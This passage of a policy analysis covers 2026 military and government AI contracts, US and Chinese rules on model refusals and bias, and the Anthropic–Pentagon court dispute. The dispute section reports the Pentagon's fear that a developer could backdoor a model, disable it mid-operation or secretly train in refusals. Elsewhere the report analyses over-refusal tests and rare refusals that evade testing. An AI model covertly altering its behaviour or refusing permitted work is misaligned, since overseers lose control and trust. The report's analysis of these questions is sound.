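OpenAI was also confident because its agreement allows only cloud use, and it said fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device itself. That argument is good for drones that must keep working after they lose their connection, but weaker for drones that stay connected. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* describes a $100 million Pentagon competition for technology that turns spoken commands into digital instructions for coordinating autonomous drones. A model in the cloud might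 be able to do some of that work.

### Whether the limits hold if the law changes

A contract that relies on existing law protects less if the government can change that law. OpenAI responded that its contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so the Pentagon would have to meet the current standards even if the rules were later relaxed.

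The published wording gives this claim little support. The only rule it cites with a version date is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons ("dtd 25 January 2023"), and that citation is in a sentence about verifying and testing weapons before deployment. The sentence about human control has no date, and the natural reading of "requires" is whatever the rules require when the Pentagon uses the system.

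The intelligence clause has the same weakness, because the rules it relies on can change. It cites the National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, and Congress has amended both many times since passing them. A president can amend Executive Order 12333, the main order on intelligence activities, without Congress. The clause also refers to "applicable" Pentagon directives, which normally means the ones in force at the time.

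If the Pentagon replaced its weapons policy in 2027 and no longer required human control of drones that defend a base, OpenAI would have to argue that the 2023 policy still applied. It might win, because the contract names that version and a court could decide that the parties meant to keep all of its requirements. But the Pentagon would have a simpler argument that the restriction does not apply because its policy no longer requires human control.

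The rules that apply to a contract could realistically change after it is signed. In the January memorandum, Hegseth told the CDAO to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the new strategy, and let the new Barrier Removal Board waive requirements not set by statute. It is unclear whether the board could waive parts of the weapons policy. A clause that fixed every rule as of the date of signing would keep later changes from affecting the contract, and OpenAI may have such a clause that it has not published. The Intercept (2026) asked the company for specific contract language in March and received only links to Altman's earlier public statements.

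### The surveillance wording and the March additions

Critics focused on surveillance because much of what worries them may be legal, in which case a promise to obey the law would not prevent it. Fortune (2026) explained that AI can combine scattered data about a person's location, finances and searches into a detailed picture of their life. Some legal experts saw a gap in the law on doing this to Americans at scale.

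The original contract ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities". Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argued that almost any constraint would make the monitoring no longer "unconstrained", that data a broker sells openly might not count as "private information", and that "these authorities" are the same laws under which agencies already buy data. The Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, told Congress in 2021 that it bought bulk smartphone location data and did not believe it needed a warrant.

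OpenAI staff replied in public, not always consistently. Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security partnerships, first said the Pentagon had no legal authority for this kind of surveillance. She later conceded that OpenAI could not prevent an agency from buying commercial data, but said the contract included a binding ban on mass domestic surveillance. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, said the company and the Pentagon both understood the contract to prohibit the analysis of bulk data on Americans. Neither cited a clause to support this, and a shared understanding is hard to enforce if one side changes its mind.

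On 2 March OpenAI published additional wording to address this objection. Under this wording, the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon understands this to prohibit "deliberate" tracking or monitoring, including with personal data it buys commercially. OpenAI also said the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use its services without a new agreement.

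The additions are an improvement because they cover bought data, the largest gap, and no longer contain the word "unconstrained". They also show that outside criticism can lead to a tighter military contract within days. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed to the change after a widespread backlash but had not yet formally signed it. Tech Policy Press questioned how the administration could accept the kind of restriction from OpenAI that it had treated as an attempted veto when Anthropic asked for it.

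The new wording has its own qualifications. The main sentence opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", which might only describe the ban or might limit it to surveillance that is already illegal. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" would probably allow an analyst studying foreigners to process Americans' data along the way. The ban may also cover only this agreement. Poulson notes in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that OpenAI had a separate active contract with US Cyber Command when it published the additions. The terms of that contract could differ.

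These changes limit how the model is used and don't affect the model itself. OpenAI's best reply to its critics is that it doesn't depend on these limits, because it can build its own into the safety stack. Tillipman, quoted in Transformer, identified the difficulty with that reply: "If the safety stack blocks a lawful use, which provision controls?" The contract allows all lawful purposes, while OpenAI claims full discretion over the safety stack, which might block some of them. If the permission takes priority, the Pentagon could demand that OpenAI remove a classifier, but if OpenAI's discretion takes priority, the company can in practice prohibit uses the contract permits.

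The answer may be in the 27 February version that The Intercept obtained, but the government redacted the whole "System Oversight" section. Evans told The Intercept in September that the signed agreement reflects all three of OpenAI's red lines, but gave no further wording.

### Google's April 2026 agreement

In April Google extended its existing contract so that the Pentagon could use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. According to reports, Google also agreed to help change its safety settings and filters when the government asks. By contrast, OpenAI says that under its own arrangement it decides what its safety stack blocks.

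The evidence for this promise is thin because it comes from a single outlet, The Information. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* had its own source for the "all lawful use" clause, but attributed the term on safety settings to The Information. Tom's Hardware also relied on The Information's report, and the legal researcher whom Nolan interviewed may have done the same, so their accounts add little evidence. Google did not deny the term in the statement Axios quoted, which said the company remained committed to the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight".

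Even if the report is accurate, "safety settings and filters" could cover very different changes. Google already lets commercial developers who build on Gemini adjust the thresholds of some content filters, so a promise to help the Pentagon do the same would be ordinary customer service. It would be a large concession, however, to promise to retrain Gemini until it stopped refusing questions about targets. The wording fits filter adjustments better, since settings and filters are usually separate from a model's weights, but removing filters can still greatly change what users receive.

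The reported limits on use are also weaker than OpenAI's. Tom's Hardware describes wording that the system "shouldn't" be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. If the contract itself uses "should" instead of "shall", a court might well treat the limits as non-binding. The contract also reportedly denies Google any right to "veto lawful government operational decision-making". Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

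Google has also refused some military work by withdrawing. It left the drone competition in February, officially for lack of resources, but according to internal records seen by Bloomberg, an ethics review came first. It is much easier for a company to decline to build a particular product than to control how customers use a general one.

OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms it had given OpenAI. If the reports are right, Google agreed to looser terms two months later, so either the Pentagon did not offer Google the same terms or Google did not insist on them. The theory of buyer power roughly predicts this loosening. But one contract is weak evidence of a trend, and OpenAI's own terms had become tighter in the meantime.

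### The May 2026 agreements and the missing text

PrivacySavvy's *Pentagon Signs AI Deals With Google, Amazon, and OpenAI Raising Privacy Fears* lists the seven companies that signed agreements for classified networks in May: Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, Reflection, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The agreements probably contained the standard "any lawful use" language, since Hegseth's deadline for it was two months away.

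The same clause would affect these companies differently. Amazon and Microsoft run cloud services on which customers can use other companies' models, and a host that accepts "any lawful use" has not promised anything about how those models behave. Nvidia, mainly a chipmaker, also releases models whose weights anyone can download, and Reflection, a start-up, plans to do the same. If the Pentagon holds a model's weights, its engineers can retrain the model to refuse less, so it would not need a clause about refusals, and the change would not appear in any contract.

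In September The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release the other companies' contracts for classified networks, which limits what anyone can learn by comparing the documents. For example, OpenAI's section on system oversight appears in its classified agreement, and the matching agreements for Google and xAI are among the missing papers. The released papers for Google and xAI have no such section, but this doesn't show that OpenAI negotiated a protection the others lack.

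Draft contracts are hard to interpret without knowing who wrote them. The wording on "minimal refusal rates" is evidence of what the Pentagon wanted because, by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon wrote it. If the author of a released draft is unknown, similar wording could just as easily be something a company offered. If the final contract lacks that wording, the parties may have dropped the idea or moved it to an annex. To find out what happened, a reader would need the successive versions, with dates and the name of whoever proposed each change.

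Even the complete contracts would not show whether a developer changed its model. A developer can promise to refine a model and then find that the commercial version already does what the customer wants, or it can retrain a model to please a customer who never put the request in writing. Showing a change requires evidence about the model itself, such as its answers to the same questions before and after the contract.

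## Government rules on what models may say or refuse

Outsiders can read only parts of the Pentagon's contracts, but some governments publish rules on how models should answer. The American rules are conditions of purchase, so they cover only models that federal agencies buy. China's rules cover almost any model that a company offers to the Chinese public.

### The July 2025 order

On 23 July 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which tells agency heads to buy only large language models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles". The truth-seeking principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is missing or contradictory. The ideological neutrality principle forbids slanting answers towards "ideological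 dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

The exception to the neutrality principle makes the order milder than its title suggests. Trump told the White House budget office to let suppliers be open about ideological judgements by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or test results. On a generous reading, a developer could keep a slant in its model as long as users could learn of it. Disclosure would not excuse a false answer to a factual question, because the exception applies only to neutrality.

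Agencies must put both principles into their contracts. If a supplier breaks them and does not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier the cost of taking the model out of service.

### What suppliers have to show

In a memorandum of 11 December 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, budget office director Russell Vought told agencies how to apply the order (Vought, 2025). He repeated the two principles almost word for word but dropped "such as DEI". Agencies must include compliance terms in every new request for a language model, and should add them to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending one. National security systems are exempt, so the guidance would cover a Pentagon payroll chatbot but not a model that helps to choose targets. Vought nevertheless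 encouraged agencies to apply the principles to exempt systems too.

Suppliers show compliance mainly with documents. At a minimum, they provide an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores, guidance for users, and a way for users to report biased answers. Large developers already publish most of this for their commercial customers, so a company could probably meet the minimum without changing its model.

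An agency that wants more information can ask about the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters block, and any changes the developer made to satisfy another government's rules. It can also ask for the results of bias tests, such as Vought's example of a test with pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester might ask for one essay in favour of gun control and another against it, then compare their length and tone and check whether the model refused either request.

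Writing in Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. A supplier that chooses its own test questions can choose ones its model handles well. However, the supplier's statements still have legal consequences. Vought told agencies to label the relevant requirements as "material to eligibility and payment", which makes it easier to terminate the contract if a supplier refuses to correct a problem. The label may also help the government sue under the False Claims Act, which can make a company pay three times the government's loss for knowingly making a false claim. A cautious supplier might promise less about its model's neutrality, which would cost less than retraining it.

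The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

### The clause that would have banned refusals

On 6 March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA) released a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), that would have let the government use a supplier's AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". Under the clause, the system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's discretionary policies. This would have extended the Pentagon's "any lawful use" terms to civilian agencies and added a direct limit on refusals, which Hegseth's January memorandum did not contain.

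GSA then added that the ban did not require a supplier to retrain a model or alter its weights. This would have left a large gap, because most refusals are trained into the weights. A supplier would have had to switch off a filter that blocked a lawful request, or delete a system prompt instruction to decline it. If the model still refused because of its training, the supplier could have argued that GSA had no right to demand a change. An official could have replied that the supplier must get an answer another way, perhaps by substituting a different model. GSA did not explain which reading it intended.

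The ban would also have applied to companies that do not make models. A contractor using another company's model would have been responsible for the developer's compliance, even though it could not change the developer's policies.

On 17 June GSA published a new draft. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) reports that it drops both the ban on refusals and the "any lawful" licence. The government would get only the commercially available features it needed for the contract, and these would normally include the model's ordinary refusals. The law firm says the industry immediately criticised the March draft, including its broad licence. Companies therefore seem to have influenced GSA to drop terms that might have changed their products.

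But the June draft was stricter about slant. It required suppliers to ensure that a model followed the two principles, whereas in March they only had to make "commercial efforts" to do so, and a supplier could no longer defend itself by showing that it had followed normal commercial practice. GSA also listed ways slant might enter a system, including the choice of training data, fine-tuning, system prompts and the documents a model retrieves while answering.

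The Business Software Alliance, a software trade group, asked GSA to restore a softer standard that would limit the duty to commercially reasonable efforts, and to recognise that developers and government customers share responsibility. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also had "major issues" with the draft, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

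GSA issued the final text at the end of September as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA had removed most of the neutrality language, including the ban on building in partisan or ideological judgements. Suppliers must now use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model to be accurate and objective and to acknowledge uncertainty. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October.

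| Subject | March 2026 draft | June 2026 draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals under a supplier's own policies | Banned, with no duty to retrain | Ban removed | Ban not restored |
| Supplier's duty | Commercial efforts to follow both principles | Ensure that the model follows both | Reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Government's right to suspend use | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |
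| Cost of removing the model after termination for cause | Supplier pays reasonable costs | Contracting officer sets a cap | Supplier pays at most 25% of the affected order |

The final clause still leaves officials some room to object to refusals. It overrides any contractor policy or terms of service that conflict with it, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). An agency might argue that a model which declines to analyse crime by ethnicity is not objective, and that the developer's content policy does not excuse the refusal. That argument would be much harder to win than under the March draft, because the supplier would only have to show reasonable efforts. But the agency could stop using the model even if its argument failed.

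Agencies that want more safeguards could benefit from a requirement that suppliers report a material change within seven days if it materially weakens a model's safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, makes its output more biased or reduces its truthfulness. An agency that relied on a model to refuse requests for personal data would learn if a new release refused them less reliably, but this term would not give it a right to have the old behaviour restored.

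### China's conditions for a public launch

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023, and the measures took effect that August. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and may not generate content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image or promotes separatism. The article that sets these rules also covers terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information, so some of it resembles the content policies of American developers.

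Like GSA's clause, the measures became milder between the draft and the final text. An April 2023 draft required all generated content to be "true and accurate", which no language model could guarantee. The final version instead requires providers to take effective steps to improve accuracy. Regulators also exempted companies and research bodies that do not offer a model to the public in mainland China.

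A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register with the regulator before launch. A technical document from February 2024 describes the tests, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks, including political content, discrimination and privacy violations. Providers need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of sampled answers must be acceptable.

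China's rules include a separate test for refusals. Providers prepare at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample from the first set and no more than 5% of a sample from the second. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a developer cannot pass by making the model avoid politics altogether. Unlike the disputed OpenAI clause, the Chinese rules specify the kinds of question and a maximum refusal rate, which gives developers a clear target for training.

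Developers largely run these tests themselves, as American suppliers do, but the state also checks the results. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were testing models from companies including ByteDance and Alibaba with batches of questions. After launch, a provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model by further training or other means, and report the matter. Regulators can penalise providers under existing cybersecurity and data laws and order them to suspend their services.

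### Selling to the state and selling to anyone

A developer that dislikes GSA's clause can give up the federal business it covers and keep selling the same model to everyone else. Trump acknowledged this limit in the order, writing that the federal government should be slow to regulate how models work when they are sold to private customers. A developer that cannot meet China's rules is barred from offering its model to the public in mainland China, which could put a Chinese start-up with mainly domestic customers out of business.

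American constitutional law gives the government more freedom when it buys AI models than when it regulates them. A law that told every developer which political views its model may express would face a serious challenge under the First Amendment, which protects speech from government control. The government's freedom as a buyer also has limits. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made groups receiving federal money to fight HIV adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the rule controlled what they said outside the programme. A demand about the model an agency buys is therefore easier to defend than a demand about the developer's other products.

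Compliance costs also lead developers to make different choices. A developer can keep a federal customer by writing a separate system prompt, without changing its commercial model. GSA's March draft would have further discouraged changes from spreading to commercial models, because only the government could have used a model customised for it. The developer could still have made a similar change to its commercial model independently.

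A Chinese developer has little reason to make a separate version for China, because the rules cover its main market. It may train the required answers into its one model and then publish the weights, in which case users in other countries get those answers too. Filters on the Chinese website would not be included in the weights. Tests of Chinese models are needed to show how far they retain political restrictions when used abroad.

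### Whether Taiwan is a country

Suppose an official at the US Department of Commerce asks a model for a yes or no answer on whether Taiwan is a country. Taiwan has its own elected government, army and currency, but China claims it as part of its territory, and only about a dozen states formally recognise it. A developer might reasonably train its model to give these facts and decline to answer yes or no.

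The truth-seeking principle gives the developer no reason to change that answer, which is accurate and explains the disagreement. But under GSA's March draft, the official could have called it a refusal based on a discretionary policy. The developer would then have had to remove the line for government users if the refusal came from the system prompt, but could have cited the sentence about retraining and left the model unchanged if it came from fine-tuning. GSA's final clause doesn't require the developer to remove the line or retrain the model.

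Suppose the model answers that Taiwan is a province of China because a contractor built the product on a Chinese model with downloadable weights. Under Vought's guidance, the agency could ask whether anyone had modified the model to comply with a foreign government's rules. The contractor might not know, because it did not train the model. It could add a system prompt telling the model to describe the dispute, then test whether the model did so when the question was worded differently. If the prompt did not work, the contractor would need to fine-tune the model or choose another one. Disclosing the slant would not be enough, because the answer would still present a disputed claim as fact.

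A developer launching a chatbot in China would have to adapt almost every part of the system. It would remove any source from the training data if more than 5% of a sample from it was illegal or harmful, and fine-tune the model to give the official position that Taiwan is part of China. It would probably list a plain question about Taiwan's status as one the model should answer, and a request for arguments for independence as one it should refuse. It would add keyword filters and classifiers to catch prohibited answers that the model still gave after training. If a user got the model to argue for independence after launch, the developer would have to block the answer, correct the model and report the incident.

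### Hidden slant and official neutrality

The case for the American rules is clearest in routine government work. An agency might use a model to summarise 50,000 public comments on a proposed regulation. If the model consistently gave more space to one side, officials who read only the summary would probably not notice. The developer's unelected employees would have influenced the regulation without anyone intending it. Governments already check that suppliers' products work, which in this case includes representing the comments accurately.

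Trump's order also cites real failures. One image generator changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Founding Fathers. Another, according to the order, refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. Users noticed these errors because they were obvious. A small bias across thousands of written summaries would be much harder to find, which is a good reason for testing. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, told Will (2026) for *'Hallelujah'* that she agrees the government should evaluate models for bias.

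McSherry objects to the government's right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", which remains in the final clause. People disagree about what counts as ideological, and she worries that officials could use the phrase to exclude a supplier whose content they dislike. Trump's order gives this worry some support, because it treats "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" as concepts that belong to DEI, although researchers study both and disagree about the evidence. A model that accurately described research on discrimination in mortgage lending would satisfy the truth-seeking principle, but a nervous supplier might train it to avoid the subject. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes Trump condemning "woke Marxist lunacy" at the signing, and the remarks it reports include no similar complaint about right-wing slant.

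Supporters can answer that tests with paired prompts don't depend on an official's opinion. If a model writes a birthday poem for a Republican senator but refuses to write one for a Democrat, it fails the test no matter who is in power. Such tests work for poems and for essays on gun control, but they work less well when the evidence strongly favours one side. An accurate model should not be equally persuasive when arguing that vaccines cause autism and that they don't. Somebody has to decide which questions deserve equal treatment, and under the American rules the agency can make that decision.

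The government's choice of tests makes this harder to check. Under the June draft, GSA could keep its benchmarks secret unless it cited bias as the reason for acting against a supplier. There is a sound technical reason for secrecy, which is that it stops developers from training for the test. But a supplier that cannot see the questions has to guess what officials consider ideological, and its safest course is to match the current administration's views. Publishing a sample of the questions and the full scoring method would reduce the guesswork without revealing the whole test.

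The final clause drops most of the "unbiased AI principles" language, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. Suppliers must still provide documents about those principles on request. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar, greeted the cut with "Hallelujah" and said the changes showed how unworkable the requirement was. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, called the new version a better balance, but told Will that an official could still try to "force the hand of a vendor". Any later administration would inherit this power and might use it against a model it considered too sceptical about climate change.

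Chinese officials also justify their rules as protection against false and harmful content. The objection is much stronger in China because people there cannot lawfully use a public chatbot that has not met the state's conditions. Americans can use a commercial model that no agency has approved, but this protects them less if developers give every customer the version they made for the government. Trump seemed to want that result, and at the signing he encouraged "all American companies to join us".

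## The Anthropic dispute in the court records

Published contracts and purchasing rules rarely show how a government and a developer arrived at their terms. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the main exception, because Anthropic sued and both sides filed emails, memoranda and sworn statements in court. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California used these filings in a 59-page ruling in August 2026 that rests mostly on undisputed facts.

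### Three months of drafts

American intelligence and defence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. The Pentagon's security agency cleared Anthropic to support top-secret projects after vetting it for 18 months. Throughout this time, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The D.C. Circuit explained that such warfare could involve Claude identifying a military target on its own, deciding that it met the criteria for an attack and launching the weapon.

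In the fall of 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment of Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept those two. From 4 December to 4 March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

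Amodei's objections were partly technical. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that using it for surveillance could gather more information about Americans than the user intended. In an email of 15 January he said the proposed limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave", not from doubts about the Pentagon's military expertise. But Anthropic also told the court that giving up the limits would "contradict our deeply held values", and Amodei argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible. A more reliable model might remove the technical objection to autonomous weapons, but it would not resolve the objection to surveillance and could strengthen it, because the model would be better at watching people.

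Both sides also argued in public. In a long essay published in January, Amodei called for "bright red lines" against AI abuses within democracies, and press reports quoted Hegseth saying the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". In their emails, Amodei and Michael both complained about the "noise".

### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, described the meeting in a sworn statement that the government did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He did not say the model was unsafe or open to tampering. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency.

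As an alternative, Hegseth raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. This 1950 law lets the government direct private companies to supply what national defence requires. Lin later pointed out that the two threats conflicted, since one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

It is unclear whether carrying out the second threat would have changed the model itself, since the restrictions in dispute were contract terms. An order to retrain Claude would have been much more intrusive, and Lin's account of the meeting does not mention one.

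On 26 February, Amodei publicly refused to give the Pentagon the access it wanted, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide it. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to particular operations.

### The ban and the two designations

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump used a social media post to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He gave agencies that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, six months to phase it out, and threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the transition.

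Hegseth posted his own order a little over an hour later. He directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this barred a firm selling boots to the army from using Claude to run its website. The government's lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for this ban, although he never withdrew it.

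Agencies acted within hours. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, and State Department staff were told "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work that used the company's models.

The formal paperwork came afterwards. Michael finished a four-page memorandum on 2 March, Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. Hegseth relied on two statutes that define the risk differently and assign legal challenges to different courts.

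| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence law that Congress passed in the wake of a 2010 Senate report | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, "or otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" |
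| Systems covered | National security systems | Information technology more generally |
| Court that heard the challenge | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit, which has exclusive review |
| Result | Set aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

Michael kept negotiating after he called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". Two days later, on the morning of 4 March, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

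### Michael's memorandum

Michael's memorandum was the only analysis behind the section 3252 designation, and Lin quoted it at length. Michael first argued that AI models are opaque and "acutely vulnerable to manipulation", so the Pentagon would be running a model that might contain hidden biases or a backdoor. He said Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation if the company thought someone had crossed one of its red lines. He added that the model might also "drift", or get worse, as Anthropic introduced new data.

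He then argued that the company's conduct made such interference more likely. He said Anthropic had insisted on limits stricter than the law, which he thought would give it a veto over operations, and had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He also said it had used the negotiations for publicity and become "increasingly hostile" in the press, and that its leadership had questioned Claude's use in an active military operation, even though the existing terms allowed that use.

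The evidence about the approval role can be read in two ways. According to a later declaration by Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its red lines. Lin described this as an offer to permit exceptions, and it was more flexible than an absolute ban. However, it could in practice have given Anthropic a say in a particular operation, and a commander facing an incoming attack would have good reason to object to needing a software company's permission.

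There is less evidence about the questioned operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites press reports in the court record that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Lin found nothing to establish whether the executive was asking if Claude could do the work, if it was legal or if it was right. Michael identified no attempt to stop the operation, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to that use of its technology.

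The Pentagon's worry applies even to a supplier acting in good faith. A military system has to work when lives depend on it, and a supplier with strong views about how its product should behave might build in a refusal that appears at such a moment. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, had filed a brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit.

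### What a supplier can change after delivery

Anthropic answered the memorandum with sworn statements from Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, and Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. Anthropic's part in the deployment ends when it hands the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. It cannot then see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A deployed model does not change on its own, so it cannot drift in the way Michael described. Anthropic also cannot patch it like ordinary software. To change how Claude behaves, the company has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one.

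The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each replacement before anyone uses it. They give it prompts that imitate real work, then compare its answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests.

The government offered no evidence against this account, and it changed its argument. On 17 March Michael swore that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from model updates. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". They now feared that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance" to suit its moral and policy judgements.

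This is a better argument, because it concerns training, which Anthropic does control. Testing can catch a common refusal but may miss a rare one. If a new version refused one in 10,000 requests to plan a rescue, a tester who tried 1,000 such requests would have about a 90% chance of seeing no refusals. The refusal could also be unintended, since training a model to be cautious about one subject can make it cautious about others.

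But the same is true of every developer's models. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and it did not try to show that the Pentagon's existing tests were inadequate. Its remaining argument was that Anthropic, unlike its rivals, could not be trusted.

### The August ruling

Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Much of her evidence came from what officials had said. Hegseth had accused the company of "a master class in arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael had cited its behaviour in the press as a reason to consider it a risk. The two restrictions had been in force for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a security problem. Hegseth first threatened the designation after the dispute became public, and he and Trump acted the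 day after Amodei's statement.

The government replied that it would have judged the risk the same if Anthropic had refused in silence. Lin rejected this, partly because of the government's new argument about training. If officials feared that Anthropic would secretly train its values into Claude whatever the contract said, signing would not have removed that fear, so the refusal to sign could not fully explain their judgment of the risk.

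Her reasoning is most convincing about the breadth of the punishment. A worry about military software does not explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude, or why a contractor could not use it for unrelated work. It is harder to know what would have happened to Anthropic's Pentagon business alone. Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a refusal and a public criticism, so the timing fits a response to either. Two days earlier, Hegseth had threatened to make the designation if Anthropic did not accept the clause.

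Lin also ruled that the designation fell outside section 3252. Congress wrote that law to stop covert attacks by adversaries, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions described those adversaries as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Openly insisting on a contract term is not covert sabotage. Government lawyers argued that a frustrated Anthropic might turn to sabotage, but Lin found no articulable basis for that suspicion.

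The Pentagon also broke its own procedures. Its regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. Hegseth had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his letters mentioned none. Anthropic had no chance to correct Michael's mistaken belief that it could access deployed models. Lin treated this as a clear example of why the Constitution normally requires advance notice.

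The government's later dealings with Anthropic reinforced her view that national security was a pretext. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model the company was offering for defensive cybersecurity. The press reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it. The government did not explain why it would want such help from a company it considered a potential saboteur.

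Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and some agencies won because they had done little or nothing to carry out the ban. She also stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier and to end its contracts lawfully. Under her ruling, a developer could therefore still lose the Pentagon as a customer over unwelcome limits on its model, but the government could not also publicly blacklist the developer for criticising the government.

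### The September ruling

The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It did not want to manage how the Pentagon "secures vital AI technology during an active military conflict". At the hearing in May, two of the three judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, focused on how unpredictable AI models are. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

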